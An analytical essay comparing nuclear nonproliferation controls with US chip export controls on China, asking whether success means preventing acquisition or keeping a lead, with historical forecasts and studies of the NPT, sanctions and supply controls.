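# How to judge success: nuclear nonproliferation and the US lead over China in AI

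## Two purposes of export controls: preventing acquisition and keeping a lead

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer of goods, materials and knowledge to foreign buyers. Two of the best-known cases are the controls on nuclear equipment, which a group of supplier countries has run since the 1970s, and the controls on advanced computer chips, which the United States has applied to China since October 2022. Both are supply-side controls, meaning that they restrict what a buyer would need to build something, but their purposes differ. A country that refuses to sell a uranium enrichment plant wants to prevent the buyer from ever having a nuclear weapon. The US government stops the chip designer Nvidia from selling its best products to Chinese companies in order to keep Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) behind American AI, knowing that China already has AI and will go on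 developing it.

The first purpose of export controls is to prevent a given state from ever acquiring a given capability. People usually judge nuclear nonproliferation this way, by pointing out that far fewer states have the bomb than President Kennedy feared in the early 1960s. The second is to stay ahead of a rival that already has the technology. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) gives the purposes of the chip controls as slowing China's chip industry and retaining US leadership in the computing capabilities that AI depends on. Neither of these requires that China never acquire the technology.

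The goal determines what an observer has to measure. If the goal is prevention, the measure is the number of states that have nuclear weapons. A state with one warhead counts as much as a state with thousands. The supplier's own progress doesn't affect the count, and a state that builds a bomb is counted even if export controls delayed it by ten years.

There are at least three ways to measure a lead. If L is the leader's level and F is the follower's, the lead can be the ratio L/F, the difference L − F, or a lag in time. The lag commonly means either how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. These are equal only if the follower takes as long to get from F to L as the leader did. The same ratio can also correspond to different lags, depending on how fast the leader has been advancing. If the leader's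 level multiplies by a steady factor g each year and the ratio is R, the leader was at the follower's current level log R / log g years ago. A tenfold ratio is therefore a lag of about 3.3 years if the leader's level doubles annually, but only about 1.7 years if it quadruples annually.

The invented figures below show how the same export controls can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a technology becomes dangerous at a level of 100, and the leading country restricts sales to a rival for five years.

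| Invented case | Leader's level, start and end | Rival's level, start and end | Leader's multiple of the rival | Prevention goal (rival stays below 100) | Lead goal (multiple does not shrink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast leader | 200, then 1,200 | 50, then 120 | 4, then 10 | Failure | Success |
| Slow leader | 200, then 240 | 50, then 90 | 4, then 2.7 | Success | Failure |

In the slow leader's case, the difference between the two is 150 at both the start and the end, so an official who measured the lead as a difference rather than a ratio could report that it had held.

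### The nuclear suppliers

The precedent for prevention is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales, which they published in 1978. Under these rules, members sell listed items only if the buyer's government promises not to use them for a nuclear explosive and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members also agree to be especially restrained in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because those plants can make the material for a bomb. In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

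Under these rules, a buyer can acquire a great deal of nuclear technology and run power reactors for decades. The suppliers meet their goal as long as the buyer never builds a weapon, no matter how its reactors compare with the newest designs.

The same type of goods can be controlled for either purpose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The goal of this chip control would be close to prevention, because a state outside the scheme would get no advanced chips, however far ahead or behind it was. Belfield's case rests partly on how few firms make the goods. By his count, each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between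 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Having so few suppliers makes a control easier to enforce, whether the goal is to exclude a rival or to stay ahead of it.

### COCOM and a lead counted in years

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, is the precedent for using export controls to keep a lead. It began work in 1949, and its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and, later, Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, software, telecommunications and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM's lessons for today's controls on China, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement that never had treaty status. The members disbanded it in 1994.

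In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the export control system. *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* gave COCOM's objective as preserving the gap in military systems, by acting "to deny-or at least to delay" Soviet access to technology that would narrow it. The panel also held that the West could sustain its lead only by both maintaining a vigorous technological base at home and slowing the outward flow of technology. The size of the lead therefore depends on the leader's own progress as well as on the controls, and it can grow even if the controls do nothing.

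US officials measured this lead in years. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) has the most explicit method: it counted the years between an American company's first delivery of a civilian computer product and the appearance of a functionally equivalent Soviet product. By that measure, the United States led by at least three years in internal memory devices, four to six in microprocessors and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. American buyers had had a commercial supercomputer since 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

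First-delivery dates don't measure quantity. The CIA acknowledged this, and thought the American lead would have been at least several years longer if the measure had included production volume and quality. Companies in the non-Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. From fragmentary information, the analysts suspected that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000. The lead in microprocessors could therefore be described as four to six years in design or as a suspected factor of 100 to 1,000 in output.

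Other estimates from the period seem to disagree about whether the gap was narrowing. In September 1985 the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* put the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years, down from ten to twelve in the mid-1970s, and attributed most of the narrowing to more than 2,500 major pieces of Western manufacturing equipment that the Soviets had bought or smuggled. Six months earlier, the CIA had expected the US lead in computers to grow slightly for the rest of the decade. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the 1987 panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap.

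Much of this conflict arises because the figures cover different things. The Pentagon described the previous ten years in one industry, the CIA forecast the next five across computing, and the National Academies averaged over nearly everything with a civilian use. The Pentagon and the CIA agree closely on the size of the lead in chips. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the intelligence agencies produced the Pentagon's paper, which probably drew on some of the same evidence.

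There is much less evidence about how much of the lead COCOM produced. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to a US lead of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. It is unclear from the wording whether the two to five years are the whole lead or the part that the controls added, and he was assessing his own program. CIA analysts listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, including production quotas, secrecy between institutes and managers with no incentive to take risks, but not Western export controls. The same analysts thought that a turnkey factory or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan would narrow a particular gap, at least for a time, so they presumably believed that withholding such things had some effect.

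One of their cases shows why a sale that would clearly fail a prevention goal may do little harm to a lead goal. In December 1976, a Japanese firm handed over to the Soviet Union, in Yerevan, a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a computer memory that both militaries valued for its resistance to radiation. The firm stopped making plated-wire memory itself that year. The plant was rated to make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 percent of capacity, and the Soviets were still behind despite having acquired the full technology. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals.

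Whether COCOM as a whole succeeded also depends on its goal. *Hard Then, Harder Now* counts it as a clear failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming and remaining a military peer, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. If the aim was to keep a Western lead in advanced military technology, the West did have a lead, but how large it would have been without the controls is an open question. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology acquisition, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

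### From a couple of generations to as large a lead as possible

After the Cold War, American policy still aimed to keep a lead, with a rough target for its size. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the target had changed. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (Sullivan, 2022) describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". Sullivan argued that this was no longer enough for technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and memory chips. In those technologies, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

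A sliding scale raises the limit on what companies may sell whenever the best product improves. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. A rule that always permits sales of chips two generations behind the best keeps the buyer's chips at a quarter of the speed of the leader's, even as both improve. If the government instead freezes the limit at today's level, the leader's chips go from 4 times as fast as the buyer's to 8 and then 16 times as new generations arrive, provided the buyer cannot make better chips itself or get them elsewhere. A frozen limit therefore suits anyone who wants the largest possible lead.

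The new wording also made success harder to define. An official can check whether a rival is two generations behind, but "as large as possible" sets no target that a policy could meet or miss. It also does not specify what to measure, so a larger lead in chip speed, in the number of chips, in months or in sales would all seem to qualify. Sullivan limited the statement to certain foundational technologies and did not say how large a lead in AI itself the chips should produce. He also said export controls could be used to harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, citing the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Success for that purpose would be measured by the damage to the adversary, regardless of how far it trailed the United States.

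### The terms and the rules

Arguments about the chip controls often use the terms "compute" and "frontier". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. According to Belfield, OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 (2019). The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

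An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a large recent example. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs access to those outputs, but not to the chips used to train the stronger model.

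Before 2022, Washington had already cut off individual Chinese firms, such as the telecommunications company Huawei. These are the main steps in the chip controls since then. The newsletter AI Central describes the diffusion rule and its withdrawal, the easing of December 2025 and the bill of March 2026.

- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department requires licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
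- 17 October 2023: the department redraws the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had modified to stay under the 2022 thresholds.
- 2 December 2024: it adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and more types of chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: it publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the whole world into three tiers for chip licences.
- April 2025: the Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits.
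- May 2025: it rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: it tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales to China after all.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: the Commerce Department puts the H200 decision into a rule, with case-by-case review of licences.
- March 2026: Congress takes up the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require tracking technology in exported chips.

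In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that it ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Because the order covered all foreigners, including allies, it looks more like an attempt to prevent anyone else from acquiring dangerous hacking ability than an attempt to stay ahead of China. Critics have judged it by whether it can prevent acquisition. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

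## Counting nuclear-armed states against the forecasts of the 1960s

The case that nuclear nonproliferation has met its prevention goal rests on how few states have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) gives a version of the case that most of its supporters would accept. Nuclear weapons have spread to new states fairly slowly since 1945, and far fewer states have them than many forecasters in the 1950s through the 1970s expected. Many governments that could have built them chose not to. Most of those that started gave up well before they had a weapon, and four states that did have weapons got rid of them. Nearly every state has also joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose non-nuclear members promise never to acquire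 nuclear weapons. In 2010 only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it.

Few people dispute these facts, but what they prove is less clear, because nine nuclear-armed states is a small number only compared with the larger number that people expected in the 1960s.

### What Kennedy forecast

Kennedy made his first forecast as a candidate, in his third debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960. He cited indications that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity", including China, by the end of the presidential term in 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In the same year the National Planning Association, a private research body, concluded that 12 countries could each produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of such forecasts.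 Kennedy may not have been far off if he meant countries able to build a bomb, but if he meant countries that had one, even his lowest figure was at least twice the actual number.

The better-known forecasts date from 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that "unless we are successful", which in context meant agreeing on the test ban, the world might have 10 nuclear powers "instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Both statements are about what may happen, and the first applies only if there was no agreement on the test ban.

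| Forecast | Number of states | Nuclear-armed states at that date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 with "a nuclear capacity" | 5 |
| March 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 5, or 6 with Israel |
| March 1963, for 1975 | 15 or 20 | 5 to 7, depending on Israel and India |
| March 1963, for the 1970s | 15, 20 or 25 | At most 8, with South Africa at the end of the decade |

The last column is uncertain because some states are hard to classify. Israel has never announced a test or admitted to having weapons, though historians usually date its first ones to about 1967. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful, and did not declare itself a nuclear weapon state until 1998. Even the highest count for 1975 is less than half of Kennedy's lower figure for that year, and the world has still not reached the 10 nuclear-armed states he feared for 1970.

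Later writers have overstated the forecasts. Yusuf gives the 1963 figure as 15 to 25 new nuclear states, which would mean a total of 19 to 29. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, describes the 1960 remark as a forecast of up to 20 new nuclear weapons states. But Kennedy's phrase "instead of 4" shows that his 1963 totals included the existing four. The mistake makes nonproliferation look more successful by adding four to the number of predicted states that never appeared.

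### The Defense Department's list

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces the 1963 warning to a secret study by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense. McNamara sent the president two versions, in July 1962 and February 1963. Both covered how nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban.

In the 1962 version, as Burr describes it, McNamara started from resources and found up to 16 countries that could produce and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years. He then weighed their reasons for and against doing so, and concluded that only a few would go ahead. He thought the likely candidates were China, Israel, India, Sweden and possibly South Africa. A Chinese bomb might put pressure on Japan and Australia to build their own. He also saw pressure on West Germany and Italy, but thought a nuclear force shared among the NATO allies could relieve it.

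In 1963 McNamara cut the count from 16 countries to the 8 that would be able to explode a device within six years. The number fell because he had applied a stricter test, not because the danger had halved in seven months. His table gave each country's time to a first test, the further time needed to put weapons on aircraft and missiles, and a grade for motivation. Canada could have tested in one or two years, sooner than any country except China, but its motivation was "very low". Only France, which had already tested, and China rated "high". Israel and Egypt rated "moderate to high", although Egypt was more than ten years from a test. McNamara added that the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five, after which many more countries could follow.

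It is unclear which eight countries he meant. Lavoy's text names China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. But the table Lavoy reproduces omits South Africa, gives Australia's time to a first test as "unclear", and puts Canada and Italy within six years. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), an estimate for the whole US intelligence community completed that June, also lists Canada and Italy, and its times match the table's for every shared country except China. Lavoy's eight resemble the countries that McNamara had discussed in 1962 as likely to acquire nuclear weapons or under pressure to do so. The table therefore seems to rank countries by ability, while Lavoy's list seems to take some account of intent. Three of the eight countries judged able to build weapons went on to do so (China, India and Israel),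 compared with four of Lavoy's eight, which include South Africa.

Eight more nuclear-armed countries would have raised the total from four to 12, so Kennedy could reach 15, 20 or 25 only by counting some of the many others that might follow once costs fell. He also left out McNamara's distinction between countries that could build a bomb and countries that wanted one, which Yusuf thinks made independent experts more alarmed.

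The CIA estimate distinguished ability from intent and came much closer to what happened. Its analysts estimated that a minimal program, producing one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, which many governments could afford. But they expected politics to matter more than wealth or skill. Beyond the four existing nuclear powers, they believed only China had started a weapons program, and that Israel would probably attempt one in the next several years unless outsiders deterred it. They thought India probably would not start one merely because China had tested, and they expected West Germany to stick to peaceful work for the next few years. Counting the countries with both ability and intent gives six (the four existing powers, China and Israel), which matches the number of nuclear-armed states in 1970.

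### States that gave up weapons or programs

Renunciation, the other half of the standard case, covers decisions ranging from destroying finished bombs to closing a committee that had never built anything.

| State | How far it went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six weapons that aircraft could deliver | The government ended the program in 1989 and dismantled the weapons |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | Inherited Soviet weapons in 1991, without operational control of them | Sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996 |
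| Iraq | Large secret enrichment effort that made no highly enriched uranium | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then inspections |
| Libya | Bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design on the black market | Agreement with the United States and Britain in 2003 |
| Argentina, Brazil | Built enrichment plants outside international inspection | Civilian governments agreed on mutual inspections around 1990 |
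| South Korea | Tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium | American pressure in the 1970s |
| Taiwan | Reactor and laboratory work on plutonium | American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
| Sweden | Advanced weapons research and plans for plutonium production | Abandoned in the 1960s |
| Switzerland | Studies and planning | Formally closed in 1988 |

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up nuclear weapons, but they are weaker precedents because they inherited theirs from the Soviet Union and could not readily have used them. Potter found that the NPT was only a secondary influence on all three decisions. Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse and separatism in Crimea more than foreign attack, and knew that their access to Western capital depended on giving up the weapons.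 Kazakhstan's leaders were in no hurry and saw the weapons as bargaining chips. Belarus's decision depended heavily on Stanislav Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

The number of successes depends on what counts as trying to get nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way set out a widely used scale in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). A state explores nuclear weapons once its leaders authorise a study of the option or link nuclear research to the defence agencies that would run a program. It pursues them once it goes further, for example when the cabinet decides to acquire a weapon or engineers develop technology that has no other use. It acquires them with its first explosion or first complete weapon. Philipp Bleek later extended this kind of classification in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017).

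| Coding rule | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Recognised by the NPT as nuclear-weapon states | 5 |
| Have nuclear weapons today | 9 |
| Have ever built nuclear weapons | 10 |
| Have ever built or inherited them | 13 |
| Have ever pursued them (Bleek) | 17 |
| Have ever explored them (Bleek) | About 31 |

Of about 31 states that explored building nuclear weapons, 21 (68 per cent) never built one. Of the 17 that pursued them, only 7 (41 per cent) stopped short, including Iran, whose case is still open. An advocate of the nonproliferation system can therefore cite the first rate and a sceptic the second, even if they agree about every country. The table excludes states that only host another country's weapons. Counting Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which have long hosted American bombs, would raise today's total from nine to at least 14.

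The rule also affects which policies get credit. Switzerland's studies and South Korea's attempt to buy a plutonium plant both count as exploration that ended without a bomb, but only South Korea's attempt gave a foreign government much to stop.

### Whether the forecast was a fair baseline

Kennedy warned of what might happen unless negotiators agreed on a test ban. He wanted a ban on all tests, but talks on one failed over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its soil. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead signed a limited treaty that left underground testing legal. France and China refused to join. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that some of Kennedy's advisers doubted the limited treaty could check proliferation but "believed it was worth a try". The NPT followed in 1968.

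The world Kennedy described, one without a successful nonproliferation policy, never came about, so nobody can check his figures against it directly. The number of nuclear-armed states could be small because the policies worked or because few governments ever wanted the bomb. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of what governments intended before the policies took effect.

Yusuf's review suggests that the forecasters started too high. He found that projections were generally far more pessimistic than what happened, and that independent experts erred more than intelligence agencies. He attributes much of the early error to a belief that technology drove proliferation. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. An American intelligence estimate in the State Department's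 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) graded countries' capabilities with up to three crosses in each of four columns, giving Canada eleven crosses and Israel three.

The lists that Yusuf collected can be scored by how many of the countries on them ever built a weapon.

| List | Candidates named | Later or already built weapons |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 26 | 4 |
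| US intelligence, 1963, by ability | 8 | 3 |
| US intelligence, 1966 | 4 | 3 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966, by 1995 | 24 | 2 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | 2 |

In 1966, intelligence analysts left out the rich countries and considered which states were likely to want a bomb. They named India as the only probable new nuclear state, and Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt as the states most likely to want weapons within a decade. Of these four, only Egypt never built a weapon. Beaton, a British writer who had been relatively optimistic in 1962, changed his mind after China's test and expected as many as 32 nuclear states by 1995. Most of the countries he named were in Europe. North Korea is not on any of the five lists.

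Forecasters tended to overestimate how many states would try to build nuclear weapons, but they sometimes underestimated how quickly a determined state could do it. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and in 1957 it placed China in the lowest tier of candidates.

Hymans makes a stronger challenge in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that Washington has exaggerated both the desire for nuclear weapons and the ease of making them. On desire, he points out that the bomb is useless for nearly all military purposes, so a government that abstains is usually following its own interest and needs little restraining. The predicted cascades did not follow India's test, the exposure of Israel's arsenal or North Korea's tests. On ease, he compared 17 "dedicated" projects, those with a clear commitment to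 the bomb from the top of government. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. Most early projects were in countries where scientists could run their own work, whereas many later ones answered to rulers who interfered, promoted loyalists and punished bad news. The countries whose projects failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded, so lack of money does not explain the slowdown. Iraq spent about a billion dollars on enrichment and produced no highly enriched uranium. China is an apparent exception, since it was poor and in political turmoil but tested a bomb after nine years. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who headed the project and shielded its experts from Mao's politics.

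The usual reply to this kind of argument is that the warnings caused the policies that made them false. The documents support the claim that the warnings influenced policy. Burr and Montford write that fear of proliferation was one of Kennedy's central motives for seeking a test ban. In the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, President Johnson's advisers argued that a major American effort had promise of "halting or retarding" the spread. Lavoy goes further, stating that nonproliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that proliferation slowed considerably "as a result".

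The second step needs more evidence than the order of events. One of the three measures that Lavoy lists from Kennedy's time was a shared NATO force, intended partly to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. NATO never created the force, but West Germany still never built a bomb. The Kennedy administration also considered attacking China's nuclear sites but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The particular policies that the warnings prompted do not match the outcomes very well, though neither case proves that policy was useless. West Germany, for instance, still had an American security guarantee.

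By 1985 American intelligence analysts thought the outlook had improved mainly because incentives to build weapons "have not been as strong as once thought", according to a memorandum that Lavoy quotes. They added that where incentives had changed in the previous decade, the change had almost always increased the drawbacks of building weapons and reduced the rewards. They also saw the nonproliferation system as a strong force by then. On this account, the forecasts had been too high and policy had also helped.

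The forecasts seem to have missed partly because they were bad guesses and partly because policy worked, though the mixture probably changed over time. There is little sign that policy had to stop a bomb program in the rich countries on the lists of the early 1960s, such as Canada and Italy. The case for policy is more convincing for the CIA's 1975 list. Eight of its ten countries never built a weapon, but at least six of those eight (Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Libya and Iran) at some point did work that raised serious suspicions, and in several cases foreign pressure demonstrably interrupted it. It would be a mistake to score those six simply as bad guesses.

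### Evidence on the treaty, sanctions and supply controls

Almost every state has signed the NPT and almost none has built a bomb since, but the states that sign are not a random sample. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, whose work Potter summarises, modelled when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States in safe regions joined early, as did those that would have struggled to build weapons. States with more to lose by giving up the option of building them tended to hold out. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect, because it would include restraint that members would have shown anyway.

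Statistical studies of the treaty's effect disagree. Potter reports that Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found members only slightly less prone to pursue weapons, and concluded that the civilian technology the treaty helps to spread offsets the benefit. Bleek had earlier found that signing had no effect on whether states started a program, but that members who started one were less likely to finish. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), used a method designed to correct for states choosing whether to join, and still found ratification associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing weapons. Their result is the most favourable to the treaty, but it conflicts with Bleek's about which stage the treaty affects. All of the studies work with fewer than twenty states that ever pursued the bomb, so recoding two or three can affect the results.

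Case studies are less favourable to the treaty. Etel Solingen examined nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came before ratification. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining it. She gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that coalitions that wanted foreign trade and investment had more to lose from a bomb. Potter considers her evidence suggestive but thinks it comes from too few countries to show that the treaty had little effect.

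Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt date the change earlier, to a 1961 United Nations resolution, sponsored by Ireland, that called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The proportion of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after about 1960, which they attribute partly to a new norm that led newly independent states to regard being non-nuclear as the mark of a good citizen. But decolonisation created dozens of poor new states in those years, so the proportion would have fallen even if no government had changed its mind.

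Sanctions can work without appearing to. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a dataset of American sanctions and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. He found that sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear program already under way, but that states heavily dependent on the United States became less likely to start one after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s.

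Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters eight, and Washington then imposes sanctions on the other two, which continue anyway. An observer who looked only at imposed sanctions would report a success rate of zero, although the policy had worked in eight cases out of ten. This invented example illustrates the selection effect that Miller describes. Because of the same effect, the governments visibly under sanctions are mostly those that care least about them.

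The evidence on supply controls, which is the most relevant to chips, is mixed. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment, were more likely to acquire weapons. Yusuf likewise concludes that outside help was a major factor over the long term. If help matters, withholding it should matter too. But a state that could not buy help might have built the technology itself, more slowly. South Africa largely did so, although American analysts had judged in 1966 that it would need substantial outside help.

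In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp examined twenty countries' development of gas centrifuges, the machines that most modern programs use to enrich uranium. He concluded that even developing countries may now be able to make weapons without export-controlled technology, and that lasting restraint will have to come from reducing demand for weapons.

Kemp and Hymans both give supply controls limited credit, but for nearly opposite reasons. Kemp thinks many states could do the engineering, while Hymans thinks most recent aspirants were too badly run to do it. Hymans also argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. His main evidence is that inspectors and Western intelligence missed Iraq's program until after the Gulf War. That shows detection was poor, but export controls may still have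 hindered Iraq. Hymans himself describes the program as abjectly dependent on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", which is roughly what one would expect of a buyer shut out of the normal market.

### How delay can turn into prevention

Yusuf reports that in 1975, after India's nuclear test, CIA analysts were so pessimistic that the most realistic policy they could suggest was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Delay can turn into prevention if a government loses interest, falls, or makes a deal before its engineers finish a weapon. Otherwise, by the standard of the prevention goal, it only postpones failure.

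Slowing a weapons program can greatly raise the chance that it ends before producing a bomb. Suppose a program has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as a coup or a peace settlement. The chance that it ends before producing a bomb is about 30 per cent if the bomb takes seven years (1 − 0.95⁷) and about 58 per cent if it takes seventeen (1 − 0.95¹⁷). Out of 100 such programs, the extra ten years would prevent 28 from producing a bomb and delay 42, while the other 30 would have ended within seven years anyway. The durations are Hymans's averages for early and late successes, but the 5 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has shown that controls caused the whole ten-year difference.

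Iraq shows how hard it is to classify individual cases. Its program ended after the 1991 war, so anything that had slowed it before then could be credited with preventing an Iraqi bomb. Hymans doubts that the program would have succeeded even with more time, and suspects that Saddam Hussein had already given up on his scientists when he invaded Kuwait. He also argues that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, one of the best-known attempts at delay, backfired. In his view, the reactor was not a genuine proliferation threat, and the attack provoked Saddam into ordering a secret weapons project.

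South Korea and Taiwan are better candidates for delay that became permanent. Both needed plutonium technology and relied on the United States for defence, and American officials intervened before either had a weapon. Both later became democracies with large export industries, and so had more to lose from building a bomb. In Pakistan, the delay did not last. Suppliers withheld a plutonium plant in the 1970s, but Pakistan then built centrifuges with designs and parts obtained in Europe.

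### Arsenals, near-nuclear states and unequal dangers

The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, yet the number of nuclear-armed states is no lower. China roughly doubled its arsenal in the first half of the 2020s, to about 600 warheads, without changing the count. Arsenal size matters because the destruction a full-scale war could cause depends heavily on how many weapons each side has, and most of the world's warheads have always belonged to two states. There is still a case for ignoring size, because a newcomer's weapon, as Kennedy pointed out in 1963, might be far cruder than an American one and still two or three times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

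The count also does not measure how quickly other states could build a weapon. In 1963 the CIA expected Japan, India and others to continue their peaceful nuclear programs, in some cases far enough to significantly shorten the path to a weapon. A country that cuts its time to a bomb from six years to six months still counts as a success under the prevention goal. Governments often say that more than forty states could now build a weapon within a few years. Hymans thinks this figure is much too high because it assumes that every state with the equipment could organise the work. If he is right, estimates of the number of near-nuclear states are too high for the same reason that the forecasts of nuclear-armed states were.

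Almost nobody believes that all nuclear-armed states are equally dangerous, though a simple count treats them that way for convenience. In 1963, CIA analysts thought the proliferation likely over the next ten years would almost certainly not upset global power relations. They worried more about accidents and about local wars that could draw in the major powers. After China's test, American forecasters came to see new nuclear states in the developing world as more dangerous than those in Europe would have been. Yusuf criticises this assumption as largely deterministic.

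There is a less prejudiced reason to expect the states that get the bomb to differ from those that don't. If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions works best on governments with close ties to the United States, and the ones it fails to deter are isolated and inward-looking. Hymans expects the bomb to appeal mainly to leaders who are "paranoid and power-mad". A policy can then keep the number of nuclear-armed states low while the few that still get the bomb are more dangerous, on average, than those it stopped. North Korea, the most recent of the nine nuclear-armed states, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm.

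## The gap in computing power

The chip controls aim to keep a US lead over China in AI, and the most direct measure of their effect is the compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The controls cover chips and chipmaking equipment, so they should first affect how much computing power Chinese companies have. They affect the quality of Chinese models less directly, because quality also depends on engineers, data and algorithms.

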